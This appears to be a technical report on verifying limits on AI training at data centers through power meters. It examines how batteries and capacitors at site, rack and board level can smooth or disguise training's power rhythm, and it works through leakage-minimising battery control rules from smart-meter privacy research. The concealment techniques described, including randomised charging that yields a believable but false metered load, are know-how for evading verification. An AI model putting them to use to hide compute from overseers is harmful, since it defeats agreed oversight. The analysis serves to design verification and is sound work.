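# Where to Measure Power When Verifying AI Workloads at Data Centers with Batteries

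## The path from the grid to the chip and what a verifier wants to learn from it

An AI data center houses thousands of specialised processors called accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which train AI models and run them for users. Several proposals for international agreements would limit what these sites may do, often by capping the computation used to train a single model. Such a cap is of little use unless an outsider, called the verifier, can check it. The operator is the company or state that runs the data center, and it may wish to hide something. The operator declares a workload, such as serving a finished model to the public, and the verifier looks for signs of anything else.

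*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) separates the task of finding chips from the task of showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. Power measurements are relevant to the second task because every computation uses energy, and an inspector can clamp a meter onto a cable without relying on the operator's software. Batteries and capacitors between the meter and the chips complicate this because they can take in energy at one moment and release it at another, so the meter no longer registers what the chips draw. How much this matters depends on where the meter is, so this section follows the electricity from the grid to the chip.

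### From the grid connection to the accelerator

Sites above roughly 100 MW need to connect to the high-voltage transmission network, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of energy storage at such sites. A meter at this connection, called the grid-side meter, measures all the power the site takes from the grid, including power for cooling and lighting, but not power the site generates itself. Transformers then lower the voltage, typically to 480 V alternating current. A site battery, if there is one, connects along this part of the path and may deliver from a few megawatts to hundreds of megawatts for minutes or hours.

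The next stage is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a backup made up of a converter from alternating to direct current, a battery, and a converter back to alternating current. In "online" mode, all the computers' power always passes through both converters, while in "standby" mode it bypasses them until something goes wrong on the grid. The battery only has to last until on-site generators, usually diesel, take over. Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) say in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* that it typically lasts five minutes.

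The facility meter should sit on the supply to the computing halls, downstream (towards the chips) of both the site battery and the UPS. A UPS battery also stores energy, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe newer "grid-interactive" UPS models that charge and discharge on command during normal operation.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how power is distributed inside the buildings of a 150 MW site that Meta runs with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings of around 30 MW, with four halls in each building and three main switchboards for each hall. A main switchboard carries up to about 3 MW, of which planners assigned 2.7 MW to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling and other machinery. A meter on a main switchboard would therefore measure the power used by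 fans and pumps as well as computers, and the share used by fans and pumps changes with the weather. Smaller switchboards divide the supply further, and panels rated at 197.5 kW feed a few racks each.

A rack is a cabinet of servers. Its power supply units convert alternating current to direct current and feed a shared conductor, the direct-current bus, which powers every server in the cabinet. A rack meter can go on the alternating-current input or on the bus, and the readings at these two points can differ if the rack has its own battery. In the Meta design, a rack holds 36 GPUs within a power budget of 49.2 kW, and the GPUs typically account for more than 70% of a rack's consumption. Voltage regulators on each circuit board do the last conversion, lowering the voltage to less than a volt at very high current. A per-accelerator sensor measures the current or power of one chip, or of the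 board that carries it.

Each conversion loses some energy. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives losses of 2–3% in site distribution, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack supplies and 8–12% in the board regulators. Multiplying those ranges through leaves 77–85% of the energy at the end of the chain, before allowing for cooling or anything else in the rack. This range is calculated rather than measured, but it gives a sense of how much a verifier has to account for when comparing a meter at the grid with sensors at the chips.

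Storage can sit in three places along this path, and its size and speed differ greatly between them. The site has the large battery and the UPS. The rack has battery backup units and supercapacitors (capacitors that hold far more energy than ordinary ones). Mohammadi and colleagues rate these at kilowatts to tens of kilowatts, with responses in milliseconds to seconds. On the board, capacitors next to the chip absorb spikes within milliseconds or less. Each store directly affects the readings of meters between it and the grid.

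| Metering point | Position | Storage that can lie between the meter and the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-side meter | Connection to the public grid | Site battery and UPS, rack storage, board capacitors |
| Facility meter | Supply to the computing halls, after site storage | Rack storage, board capacitors |
| Rack meter on the alternating-current input | Where the supply enters the rack | Rack storage, board capacitors |
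| Rack meter on the direct-current bus | Inside the rack | Board capacitors, and any rack storage that joins the bus downstream of the meter |
| Per-accelerator sensor | At the board or chip | Only those capacitors that lie downstream of the sensor |

### Why training has a rhythm and serving does not

To train a large model, chips repeat one cycle an enormous number of times. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results. The next batch cannot begin without the combined result, so all the chips must wait for the slowest one. Power is high while the chips compute and lower while they communicate. Since thousands of them do this together, the rises and falls add up instead of averaging out.

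Most of the verification work relies on numbers from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, in which Ko and Zhu (2025) studied whether AI sites could set off oscillations in the grid. In their model, each training iteration takes 0.7 to 2 seconds (0.5 to 1.5 Hz). Computing fills 55 to 80% of that time, and power drops by about 30% on average for the rest. They took the iteration rate from reports that linked AI data centers to grid disturbances near 1 Hz, and the phase lengths from studies of individual GPUs. These are model values only partly based on measurements, and Ko and Zhu couldn't test them against power traces from the newest sites because operators have not published any.

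Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use the same values but apply the 30% drop only to power above a constant overhead of 250 W for every 850 W of peak computing power. The total behind the meter then falls by about 23% in each cycle (calculated from those settings), which is still easy to notice.

Other sources give quite different figures. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply, describes a single Nvidia H100 whose power draw falls by 80% almost instantly when communication starts, and gives the example of a load that drops from 35 MW to 7 MW. Mughees and colleagues mention communication periods of 25 to 50 milliseconds, which would put the frequency at 20 to 40 Hz, more than ten times higher than Ko and Zhu's. Some of the disagreement about depth probably arises because the sources describe different setups. Well-written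 training software overlaps communication with computing, and Ardestani and colleagues observed that the peaks of different GPUs and racks at Meta's site were milliseconds apart even in synchronous training. The frequency depends on the model, the batch size and the network, so 1 Hz is a reasonable working assumption, but a verifier should not treat it as fixed.

The swings are large. Ontiveros and colleagues quote Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, which reports fluctuations of tens of megawatts when all the GPUs wait for one another.

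Unlike training, serving a model to users (inference) depends on when people send requests. The system reads each prompt in a short burst of heavy computing, then produces the answer piece by piece at lower power. To keep the chips busy, it mixes many users' requests and reshuffles the mix at every step, so power pulses with each step but at no steady frequency. Separate copies of the model also run independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel. Over longer periods, inference demand follows daily and weekly cycles, as Mughees and colleagues note, while training demand does not.

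The published evidence on serving is weaker than the evidence on training. Ko and Zhu left serving out, and Kimpson and colleagues modelled it from the known behaviour of serving software without checking the model against measured traces. They also concede that some legitimate serving could look periodic, such as bulk processing of stored requests or a group of servers that only reads prompts under steady load. Ontiveros and colleagues expect serving to resemble training more as models spread across more machines. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, also has a rhythm, which Ko and Zhu put at 0.3 to 0.7 Hz. That band overlaps the one for full-scale training, so a verifier cannot tell from the rhythm alone how big or important a run is.

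### What kind of work, and how much

A verifier might want a power meter to show what kind of work the chips are doing or how much they have done. The evidence for the kind of work is how power varies over time, including whether it has a persistent rhythm, how large the swings are, and whether load follows the working day. The natural evidence for the amount is total energy. If an agreement bans training outright at a site, the verifier mostly needs to know the kind of work. The verifier also needs to know the amount if the agreement allows fine-tuning, or training below a threshold, because permitted and prohibited runs might have the same rhythm.

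Shape and energy call for different instruments. Measuring shape requires a meter that reports frequently and averages over short intervals. If the chips complete one cycle per second and each reading is a one-second average, the readings come out nearly the same and don't show the cycle. Measuring energy doesn't require that speed, but it does require good calibration, because a small constant error accumulates for as long as the meter runs. The power supplies in Meta's racks average over a one-second window, and the site's monitoring system logs the result every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues found that these readings consistently overstate what the rack consumes. That is acceptable for managing circuit breakers, but the logs would be close to useless to a verifier looking for a 1 Hz cycle, and they would need correction before being used to add up energy. The verifier would also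 be relying on the operator to supply them.

Getting from energy to an amount of computation takes one more step, and it is an awkward one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out the obvious approach: measure the chips' power over time and multiply by their energy efficiency, in operations per unit of energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the relation as

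P = r × F + P₀

where P is power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that one operation costs, and P₀ is everything else, such as idle consumption and cooling. The meter gives P alone. If r were a fixed property of the chip, the verifier could solve for F and be done. But r depends on the precision of the numbers, on the values that the chip happens to multiply, on where in memory the data sits, and on voltage. For an older generation of chips, published estimates for arithmetic and on-chip memory access run from 0.03 to 100 picojoules per operation. The operator controls nearly all of these factors. A site that performs a given number of operations and a site that performs twice as many at half the cost produce the same trace, which is why energy limits the amount of work only loosely.

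Even at a data center without energy storage, overhead is a reason to measure power closer to the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a verifier who measures only the AI chips' power doesn't have to model all the other equipment.

### Who controls what

Both 2026 papers by Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume the same division of control, which later sections of this report also use. The verifier installs and owns the meter, chooses how fast it samples, and can tell if somebody has tampered with it. The operator controls everything downstream of the meter: which jobs run and when, what other loads share the supply, the clock speeds and fans, and the power equipment, including batteries. In the detection paper, Kimpson and colleagues also assume the operator knows exactly how the verifier's test works and where its threshold lies. That seems right, because a test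 that only works while it stays secret would not last long under a treaty.

They distinguish three types of operator. A compliant operator runs only the declared workload. A benign one trains without considering whether its training will show up in the power readings. A concealing one trains and arranges its work to avoid detection. A method can do very well against the benign operator and still fail against the concealing one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), who had well-resourced states in mind as adversaries, thought that classifying workloads from power consumption would probably be difficult, but perhaps feasible if the verifier got temporary access to the operator's code and could collect correctly labelled examples.

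Trusting the meter is a large assumption, though it is easier to accept for a box on an incoming cable than for a sensor on a circuit board that the operator's technicians handle. A second assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the declared work really happened. Kimpson and colleagues rely on it when they estimate how much hidden work could fit within an energy total, but a power meter cannot confirm it. An operator could skip the declared work and use the energy for something else, and detecting this requires other methods, such as re-running a sample of the declared jobs.

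### Why operators install storage anyway

Operators have many ordinary reasons for buying a battery, so having one is not a sign that they have something to hide. The oldest reason is to keep the computers running through a power cut, which is the job of the UPS. Batteries can also help keep the grid stable. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia led data centers to switch to their backup supplies, which suddenly cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 MW. Grid companies now want large sites to stay connected through short disturbances, and storage helps the sites do this.

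Some grid operators also limit how fast demand may change. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alberta's operator limits changes to 10 MW per minute (about 0.17 MW per second) and Denmark's to 60 MW per minute. With the modelled 30% drop, a training run that draws 100 MW while computing falls by 30 MW and rises again in every cycle. Whether a limit applies to changes that fast depends on the wording of the grid code, but some requirements address oscillation directly. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites connection rules that restrict the amplitude of repeated swings, and lists rack-level storage among the ways to comply.

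Power swings are a bigger problem for sites that generate their own electricity, since they cannot count on a large grid to absorb them. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that simple gas turbines handle these swings poorly on their own, and it includes batteries or capacitors in the racks among its remedies.

Operators can also smooth their load with software, by having the chips run pointless calculations whenever power would otherwise dip. Meta does this at the site that Ardestani and colleagues describe. The dummy work can draw nearly 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the wasted electricity costs tens of millions of dollars a year at a gigawatt site. A battery returns most of the energy it stores. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for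 its Colossus data center in Memphis.

According to Mohammadi and colleagues, UPS batteries sit idle for more than 99% of their lives. An operator that lets them respond to the grid can also earn money by selling that service, or cut its own charges at peak hours.

A rule that treated storage as suspicious would therefore flag compliant operators along with concealing ones, and a rule that banned it might put a site in breach of its grid connection terms. Kimpson and colleagues accept that equipment able to flatten a training run's regular power swings may be there for reasons unrelated to concealment. A verifier has to expect batteries at compliant sites and choose its metering points accordingly.

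## How storage changes the power that an upstream meter sees

What a battery does to a meter reading follows from the conservation of energy. At any moment, the power passing a meter equals the power that everything downstream of it uses, stores or loses:

P_up = P_load + P_store + P_loss

Here P_up is the power at the meter, P_load is the power drawn by the chips and other equipment, P_store is the power flowing into a battery or capacitor, and P_loss is the power lost as heat when energy is stored and converted. P_store is positive while the store charges and negative while it discharges. The store can charge when the chips pause to communicate, making up for the missing load, and discharge when they resume computing, supplying the extra power. If it offsets the changes in load exactly, P_up stays constant.

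*Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* applies this balance to a battery and a supercapacitor at a site's grid connection. It subtracts the power the two devices supply from the load's deviation from its average, and treats the remainder as the disturbance that reaches the grid. A grid-side meter can register only this remaining variation.

A battery changes the meter reading only when it charges or discharges. If it is kept fully charged in case of a power cut, P_store is close to zero and the load's swings pass through to the meter. Ordinary UPS systems work this way, and according to *EasyRider* they were not designed to smooth swings that last for seconds. Flattening the reading requires a controller that discharges the battery when the load rises and charges it when the load falls.

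### The energy and power it takes to flatten a cycle

Suppose the load alternates between two levels, as in Ko and Zhu's model of training. In each cycle of length T, it stays at the high level for a share ρ of the time, while the chips compute, and drops by ΔP for the rest, while they communicate. The average then lies ρΔP above the low level. To hold upstream power at the average, the store has to charge at ρΔP for the whole low phase, which lasts (1−ρ)T. Multiplying power by time gives the energy it takes in:

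E = ρ(1−ρ) · ΔP · T

In the high phase, the load exceeds the average by (1−ρ)ΔP for a time ρT, so the store releases the same amount of energy it absorbed in the low phase, ignoring losses.

If ρ is 0.65, the swing is 30% and the period is one second, each kilowatt of peak load needs 0.65 × 0.35 × 300 W × 1 s, or about 68 J, of storage. Supermicro's datasheet *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists an operating power of 125 to 135 kW for a rack of 72 GPUs. A 130 kW rack would need 8.9 kJ. A 100 MW site would need 6.8 MJ, or 1.9 kWh, which is about what an electric heater uses in an hour.

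These figures are calculated, and they depend on the timing and depth of the power swings, which are uncertain. The ranges in Ko and Zhu's model give 34 to 149 J per kilowatt. If power falls by 80%, as *EasyRider* describes for a single H100, instead of 30%, the one-second cycle needs 182 J per kilowatt. Slower dips need more. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of roughly 0.3 to 5 seconds. *EasyRider* uses a version of the same trace and puts its largest dips about 22 seconds apart. If each of those dips removed 80% of the load for two seconds (an assumed length), flattening them would take about 1.5 kJ per kilowatt, or 40 kWh at a 100 MW site, which is still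 very little for a site battery.

For batteries, the power requirement is harder to meet than the energy requirement. At the 100 MW site with the 30% swing, the storage has to charge at 19.5 MW for 0.35 seconds and then discharge at 10.5 MW for 0.65 seconds. Both the converter and the battery cells must handle those powers, and the cells have limited charge and discharge rates. The battery in the *EasyRider* prototype takes at least 25 minutes to empty. A battery that took at least that long to either charge or discharge would need a capacity of about 8.1 MWh to absorb 19.5 MW, more than 4,000 times the energy that moves in each cycle. For the same reason, the prototype uses less than 1% of its battery's capacity.

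A battery with enough power to hide the workload's rhythm also has more than enough energy to do so. A verifier therefore learns little from the battery's capacity in megawatt-hours, and much more from the converter's power rating and response time. For capacitors, energy capacity matters more, because they can release energy almost instantly but hold very little.

Storage also loses a small amount of energy. If the battery and converter returned 90% of the energy put into them (again an assumption), flattening the 100 MW load would waste roughly 0.7 MW on average. The next section covers the effect on total energy.

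### What partial smoothing leaves behind

Operators have little reason to flatten their load perfectly, because they only need to stay within the grid company's limits. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that accepts 10 MW of variation from a 100 MW job. Partial smoothing is therefore likely to be common, and the usual model for it is a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and shrinks fast ones. NVIDIA uses the same term for the storage in its planned 800-volt power system. In the simplest filter of this kind, the fraction of a swing at frequency f that remains upstream is

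|H(f)| = 1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²)

The cutoff frequency f_c equals 1/(2πτ), where the time constant τ measures how slowly upstream power follows the load. After a sudden step in load, upstream power moves 63% of the way to its new level in one time constant and 95% in three.

With a time constant of 30 seconds, the cutoff is about 0.005 Hz, and a 1 Hz swing keeps only about 0.5% of its original size. For the two-level load there is also a shortcut, because the ripple that remains is close to E/τ. At the 100 MW site, 6.8 MJ divided by 30 seconds gives a ripple of 0.23 MW from top to bottom, while the load itself swings by 30 MW. (That is nearer 0.8% than 0.5%, since a two-level swing is not a pure sine wave.)

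The next table shows how much the formula leaves of several rhythms, for this filter and for a faster one.

| The pattern repeats every | Remaining with τ = 10 s | Remaining with τ = 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 1 second | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 22 seconds | 33% | 12% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |

A filter that removes almost all of a one-second power cycle still leaves a noticeable part of a 22-second cycle, and it barely affects changes that take ten minutes. Whether a meter can distinguish the small remainder from noise is a separate problem, discussed later with grid-side and facility meters.

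A filter also needs far more storage to handle a job starting or stopping than to smooth a single training cycle. If the load drops by ΔP and stays there, the store must absorb ΔP × τ before upstream power settles at the new level. For an 80% drop at a 100 MW site with a 30-second time constant, that is 2,400 MJ, or 667 kWh, about 350 times the energy of one cycle. Choukse and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about storage in racks. They thought installing enough for these ramps would rarely be worth the cost and space because the ramps are infrequent. They proposed using storage to smooth the repeating swings and GPU power controls to slow the starts and stops.

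### A working filter for one rack

A group at Stanford has built a prototype of this kind of filter. *EasyRider* and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) both describe it. The two papers also share most of their authors, so they count as one piece of evidence. The prototype delivers up to 10 kW at 400 V direct current, less than a tenth of what a GB200 rack draws. Its parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that rate, the parts for a full rack would cost less than 1.25% of the rack's estimated price of $3.7 million.

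The unit sits between a rack and the supply to its row and has three parts. Coils and capacitors form a passive filter that weakens fluctuations above about 4 Hz. A regulator holds the rack's voltage at 400 V. The third part is a lithium iron phosphate battery of about 7.4 kWh, with a converter that can move current in either direction. Analogue circuits control the battery without any software, following the equation

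di_B/dt + β·i_B + di_R/dt = 0

where i_R is the current into the rack, i_B is the current into the battery, and β is a constant, 0.1 per second in the prototype. When the rack's current changes suddenly, the battery's current changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and upstream nothing happens at first. The battery's current then fades at the rate β, and the upstream supply gradually takes over. Adding the two currents gives the upstream current, and substituting this sum into the equation turns it into the simple filter above, with τ = 1/β = 10 seconds.

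*EasyRider* also reports that upstream power takes about 30 seconds to move between steady levels. That is three time constants of about 10 seconds each, and mistaking it for one would lead a reader to expect three times as much smoothing as the prototype provides. At 1 Hz the passive filter has no effect, so the battery does all the smoothing, and about 1.6% of the swing remains upstream.

For the main test, Jensen and colleagues used a programmable load that drew power in the pattern of an H100 training job. The measured upstream power closely matched a simulation of the simple filter. Upstream power never changed by more than the design limit of 10% of rated power per second, and variation above 2 Hz stayed under a second limit that the team had chosen. In another test, which used a pattern recorded from two old Titan X GPUs training a small language model, the prototype used 19% less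 energy than a program that filled the dips in power with pointless calculations.

Nobody has tested this design on a whole data center. *EasyRider* instead scales up a measured H100 trace to represent a 40 MW cluster. In the scaled trace, a computing fault makes power fall by 193.7 MW per second, and the paper calculates that the filters would reduce this to at most 2 MW per second. The calculation assumes that all the racks behave alike and that each has its own filter. This seems reasonable for synchronous training, because filtering each rack and adding up the results is the same as filtering the total, provided no unit reaches its limits.

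Charging and discharging every second should wear the battery only slowly, because the cycles are very shallow. *EasyRider* estimates from an ageing model that the cells would last about 60 years under one measured H100 trace and about ten years under a trace with deeper and more frequent swings. Even the shorter projected life is longer than that of most accelerators.

### Where controlled storage stops behaving like a filter

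A linear filter shrinks every power swing of a given frequency by the same fraction, whatever the swing's size. But real storage has limits on its power, on how fast that power can change, and on how full or empty it may get. *Source Side Mitigation* includes all three limits in its model. When storage reaches any of these limits, the part of the swing it can't absorb passes upstream.

A 10 MW converter at the 100 MW site can raise upstream power from 70 to 80 MW during the low phase. The 3.5 MJ it collects is only enough to supply 5.4 MW during the longer high phase. Upstream power then alternates between 80 MW and about 95 MW, so about half of the original swing remains visible upstream. A converter twice that size would remove all of it. This example is calculated rather than measured, but it shows why a verifier can't apply a fixed reduction to the swing it expects.

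Delay also limits how much of a power swing a battery can smooth. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* gives lithium-ion storage a response time of about 100 milliseconds and describes this as fast enough for most AI training. That might be optimistic for a controller that only reacts to the load. If the battery's output lags behind its command with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, it would leave about 53% of a 1 Hz swing in place, using the first-order delay in *Source Side Mitigation*. The cells need not be this slow, since the Stanford converter can adjust the battery's current within one switching cycle. Software can be slower, however. According to *EasyRider*, a rack's monitoring system can take up to a second to notice a change in power, which is too late to do most of the smoothing.

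Because training repeats, though, a controller can act before the load changes. *Source Side Mitigation* tests this in simulation. Its basic controller splits the load's variation by frequency, sending the slow part to a battery and the fast part to a supercapacitor. This works less well when one workload replaces another, so a second, trained controller corrects the commands using the load over a short window ahead. In a 140-node model of the grid in north-eastern North America, the combination cut the worst disturbance to a generator's frequency from 15.1 to 1.3 thousandths of a hertz. These simulations supply the controller with the future load. An operator might know it nearly as well for a regular training job, but not for a sudden fault.

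Unlike a filter, which always produces a smoothed copy of the load, controlled storage lets the operator choose any target for upstream power within the storage's limits. This is the biggest difference from the filter model. *Source Side Mitigation* suggests either a moving average or a scheduled level as the target. With a moving average, upstream power still follows the load slowly, much as it would with a filter. With a schedule, it follows the operator's advance plan for as long as the stored energy lasts. The energy available over hours, rather than seconds, determines how long that is and how much information about the load still reaches the meter.

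Even the Stanford design needs a correction that the simple filter lacks, because small offsets and losses make the battery's charge drift. After a few hours without correction, the charge had reached about 62%. A slow software loop, which updates every five seconds and uses currents of a few milliamps, brought it back to 50% in about 20 minutes. The correction is much too small to disturb the smoothing, but it adds a slow component to P_store that is unrelated to what the chips are doing at that moment.

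### Racks that come with storage

Verifiers will find storage built into some hardware even where the operator didn't request it. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack of 72 GPUs with capacitors inside its power shelves, the trays that hold the rack's power supplies. The capacitors fill about half of each power supply and store 65 J per GPU, or about 4.7 kJ per rack. They charge when the GPUs' power draw is low and discharge when it is high.

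Supermicro's *datasheet SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026) lists the rack's operating power as 132 to 140 kW. By the formula above, flattening a one-second cycle with a 30% swing would take 9.0 to 9.6 kJ, and the capacitors hold about half that much. They could completely flatten a cycle of up to about half a second with a 30% swing, or about a fifth of a second with an 80% swing. *EasyRider* describes the capacitors as suitable for transients of up to 60 milliseconds, which is consistent with the energy they hold.

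NVIDIA reports measuring the power at a power shelf in a GB200 rack while the rack trained a language model. Power on the alternating-current side rose and fell with the load when the rack used the old power supply, but with the new one these variations largely disappeared and the peak was 30% lower. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the test doesn't show how well the new supply smooths swings that repeat every second. Perfectly flattening the 30% swing used above would lower the peak by only 10.5%, so the load in NVIDIA's test must have had much deeper swings or short spikes. The capacitors store enough energy to remove those only if they are brief. The test is good evidence that the new supplies hide fast spikes, but a slower training rhythm would probably still be partly visible upstream.

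The GB300 uses other methods at the start and end of a job. It raises the GPUs' power limit gradually when the job starts, and it keeps the GPUs drawing power for a while after the job ends before letting their power fall.

The new power supplies are also an option for GB200 racks, although an NVIDIA spokesperson would not tell Utility Dive, a trade publication, when they would be available. Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told the publication that the technology was a moderately big deal because of NVIDIA's dominance, but that it was limited to high-end systems. Large AI sites buy those systems, so verifiers could still encounter the technology there.

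NVIDIA's next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also smooths power with rack-level capacitors, according to its datasheet, and NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. Mughees and colleagues give its consumption as 190 to 230 kW. Flattening the one-second, 30% cycle in a rack of that size would take roughly 180 to 220 J of storage per GPU, about three times what the GB300 has. NVIDIA's *800 VDC Architecture*, a white paper on future power distribution, calls for just enough storage in or near the racks to give each one a stable and predictable draw. In a separate article, NVIDIA says its standard design for large AI data centers also includes site batteries.

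### Comparing the stores

Choukse and colleagues note that a GPU may exceed its rated power for around 50 milliseconds as long as its average over a second stays within the limit. Designers usually keep these overshoots from showing beyond the rack's power supplies. Rack batteries can cover the whole training cycle and, with enough capacity, the start and end of a job.

A UPS could also do some of the smoothing, and Song and colleagues cite a study that found this could be cost-effective. Sources differ on how fast site batteries work, partly because they describe different uses. Mohammadi and colleagues say they work over minutes to hours, which suits backup and cutting peak demand, while NVIDIA assigns them power shifts lasting seconds to minutes. In *Source Side Mitigation*, a site battery and a supercapacitor smooth much faster changes, though only in simulation. A verifier should not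 assume that a site battery is too slow to hide training just because it usually handles slower changes.

| Store | Position | Typical timescale | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board capacitors | Beside the chip | Under a millisecond to milliseconds | Watts to kilowatts |
| Power-supply capacitors (GB300) | In the rack's power shelves | Up to about 60 milliseconds for deep swings | 65 J per GPU, about 4.7 kJ per rack |
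| Rack battery (Stanford prototype) | Between the rack and its row | Milliseconds to tens of seconds | 7.4 kWh for 10 kW of load, far more than it uses |
| UPS | Between the site supply and the computing halls | Under 20 milliseconds for backup, 0.5 to 10 seconds for fast grid services | Hundreds of kilowatts to megawatts |
| Site battery | Near the grid connection | Seconds to hours, depending on its job | Megawatts to hundreds of megawatts |

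Choukse and colleagues concluded that the rack was the best place along this path for storage that smooths power, but they tested rack storage only in simulation. Storage further upstream can help when servers need power at different times, because one store can serve them in turn. This advantage disappears in synchronous training, where all the servers need power at once. Placing storage further upstream also exposes more equipment to the power swings, including the UPS and the distribution units.

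### Which meters the store affects

The argument about exposed equipment also applies to meters. P_store appears in the balance only for a meter upstream of the point where the store joins the supply. A meter downstream of that point reads the power going to the load, wherever that power comes from. If a site battery supplies 10 MW of a hall's consumption, the grid-side meter reads 10 MW less, while the facility meter reads the same as before. The Stanford unit smooths the supply to the row, but a meter between the unit and the rack would still show every dip.

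In NVIDIA's test, measurements inside a single rack showed smoothed power on the alternating-current input, while the direct-current bus still carried the full swings to the servers, as designed. Meters at those two points would have recorded very different power for the same job. Filling the dips with dummy calculations, by contrast, changes what the chips themselves draw, so it affects readings all along the path.

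Several storage devices can affect the same meter reading. At a site with GB300 racks and a large battery, capacitors in the power supplies first remove the fastest changes in power, and the battery then smooths what remains. Each device hides fast changes only from the meters upstream of it, so a verifier has to know where each one connects to the supply, as well as how large it is, to work out what a meter can show.

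## What a battery can hide over time and what total energy still shows

Flattening a training cycle uses a battery for a second at a time. An operator with a large battery could also choose how much power to draw from upstream, hour after hour, so that the readings reveal as little as possible about the load. Engineers have worked out how well this can succeed, though for households rather than data centers.

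A smart meter reports a home's electricity use to the utility, typically every 15 or 30 minutes. Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2017) point out in *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* that such readings can show when people are at home, what equipment they use and even which television channel they are watching. A household could add noise to the data before sending it, but the utility can get around that by fitting another sensor to the cable. An extra sensor doesn't get around a battery, because a battery changes the power that flows through the cable. The verifier is in the same position as the utility, so it would regard what this literature calls privacy as concealment.

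### How much the readings give away

The usual measure is the leakage rate, which is the average amount of information that each meter reading gives about the true demand. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, counted in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. If X_t is the energy that the load uses in step t, and Y_t is the energy that the meter records, the leakage rate over n steps is

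L = (1/n) · I(X₁, …, X_n ; Y₁, …, Y_n)

for very large n. The mutual information I(X;Y) equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about the demand beforehand and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the readings. If L is zero, the readings tell an observer nothing about the random part of the load. Without a battery the readings equal the demand, and everything leaks.

Arzamasov and Böhm (2024), in *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding*, tested 25 of the many other measures researchers have proposed against seven simple requirements, using consumption records from homes and businesses. Only five measures met at least six of the requirements, and two of those were versions of mutual information. They also simulated a home with four appliances and a scheme that swaps some of the appliances' power ranges, so that the meter shows one appliance's range while another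 is running. This hides nothing from an observer who knows about the swap, yet a measure based on correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.07. One version of mutual information stayed at 2 bits, which is exactly enough to identify one of four appliances.

Mutual information assumes an observer who knows the statistics of the load and the rule that controls the battery. A verifier may know neither, so the leakage rate is best treated as an upper bound on what the verifier could learn.

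### The best a small battery can do

Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, looked for the control rule that leaks least. In their model, the battery's charge S_t changes by the difference between what the meter records and what the load uses:

S_{t+1} = S_t + Y_t − X_t

This is the power balance from the previous section without the losses. The charge has to stay between zero and the battery's capacity, and the load always gets the energy it needs. If demand in each step is independent of demand in every other step, the lowest possible leakage rate is

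L_min = min [ H(S − X) − H(S) ]

where X is the demand in one step, S is the battery's charge, and the minimum is over all probability distributions that the charge could have. Information theorists call this a single-letter result, because it needs only one X and one S instead of endless sequences of them.

In the smallest example, demand is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the battery holds one unit. Without the battery, each reading leaks 1 bit about demand. Drawing a unit from the grid whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full also leaks 1 bit per reading. Each reading then depends only on the battery's charge, but an observer can work out the charge from each reading, and the demand from the changes in charge.

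The best rule uses chance. If the battery is empty and the load needs a unit, the operator has to buy one. If the battery is full and the load needs nothing, the operator cannot buy any. In the other two situations, buying and not buying are both possible, and the operator tosses a coin. The charge is then 0 or 1 with equal odds, so H(S) is 1 bit. The difference S − X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives

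H(S − X) = ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

The leakage rate is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bit per reading, half of what it was.

A single reading under this rule matches the demand three times out of four, which reveals only about 0.19 bit (calculated) about the demand. The rest of the leakage comes from the sequence of readings, because the battery can never let their total differ from total demand by more than one unit.

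Under the best rule, the metered sequence also has exactly the same statistics as the real demand. The meter records a believable load instead of a flat line, but it isn't the load that ran. A verifier who only looks for suspiciously steady power could miss this.

### Larger batteries and arbitrary loads

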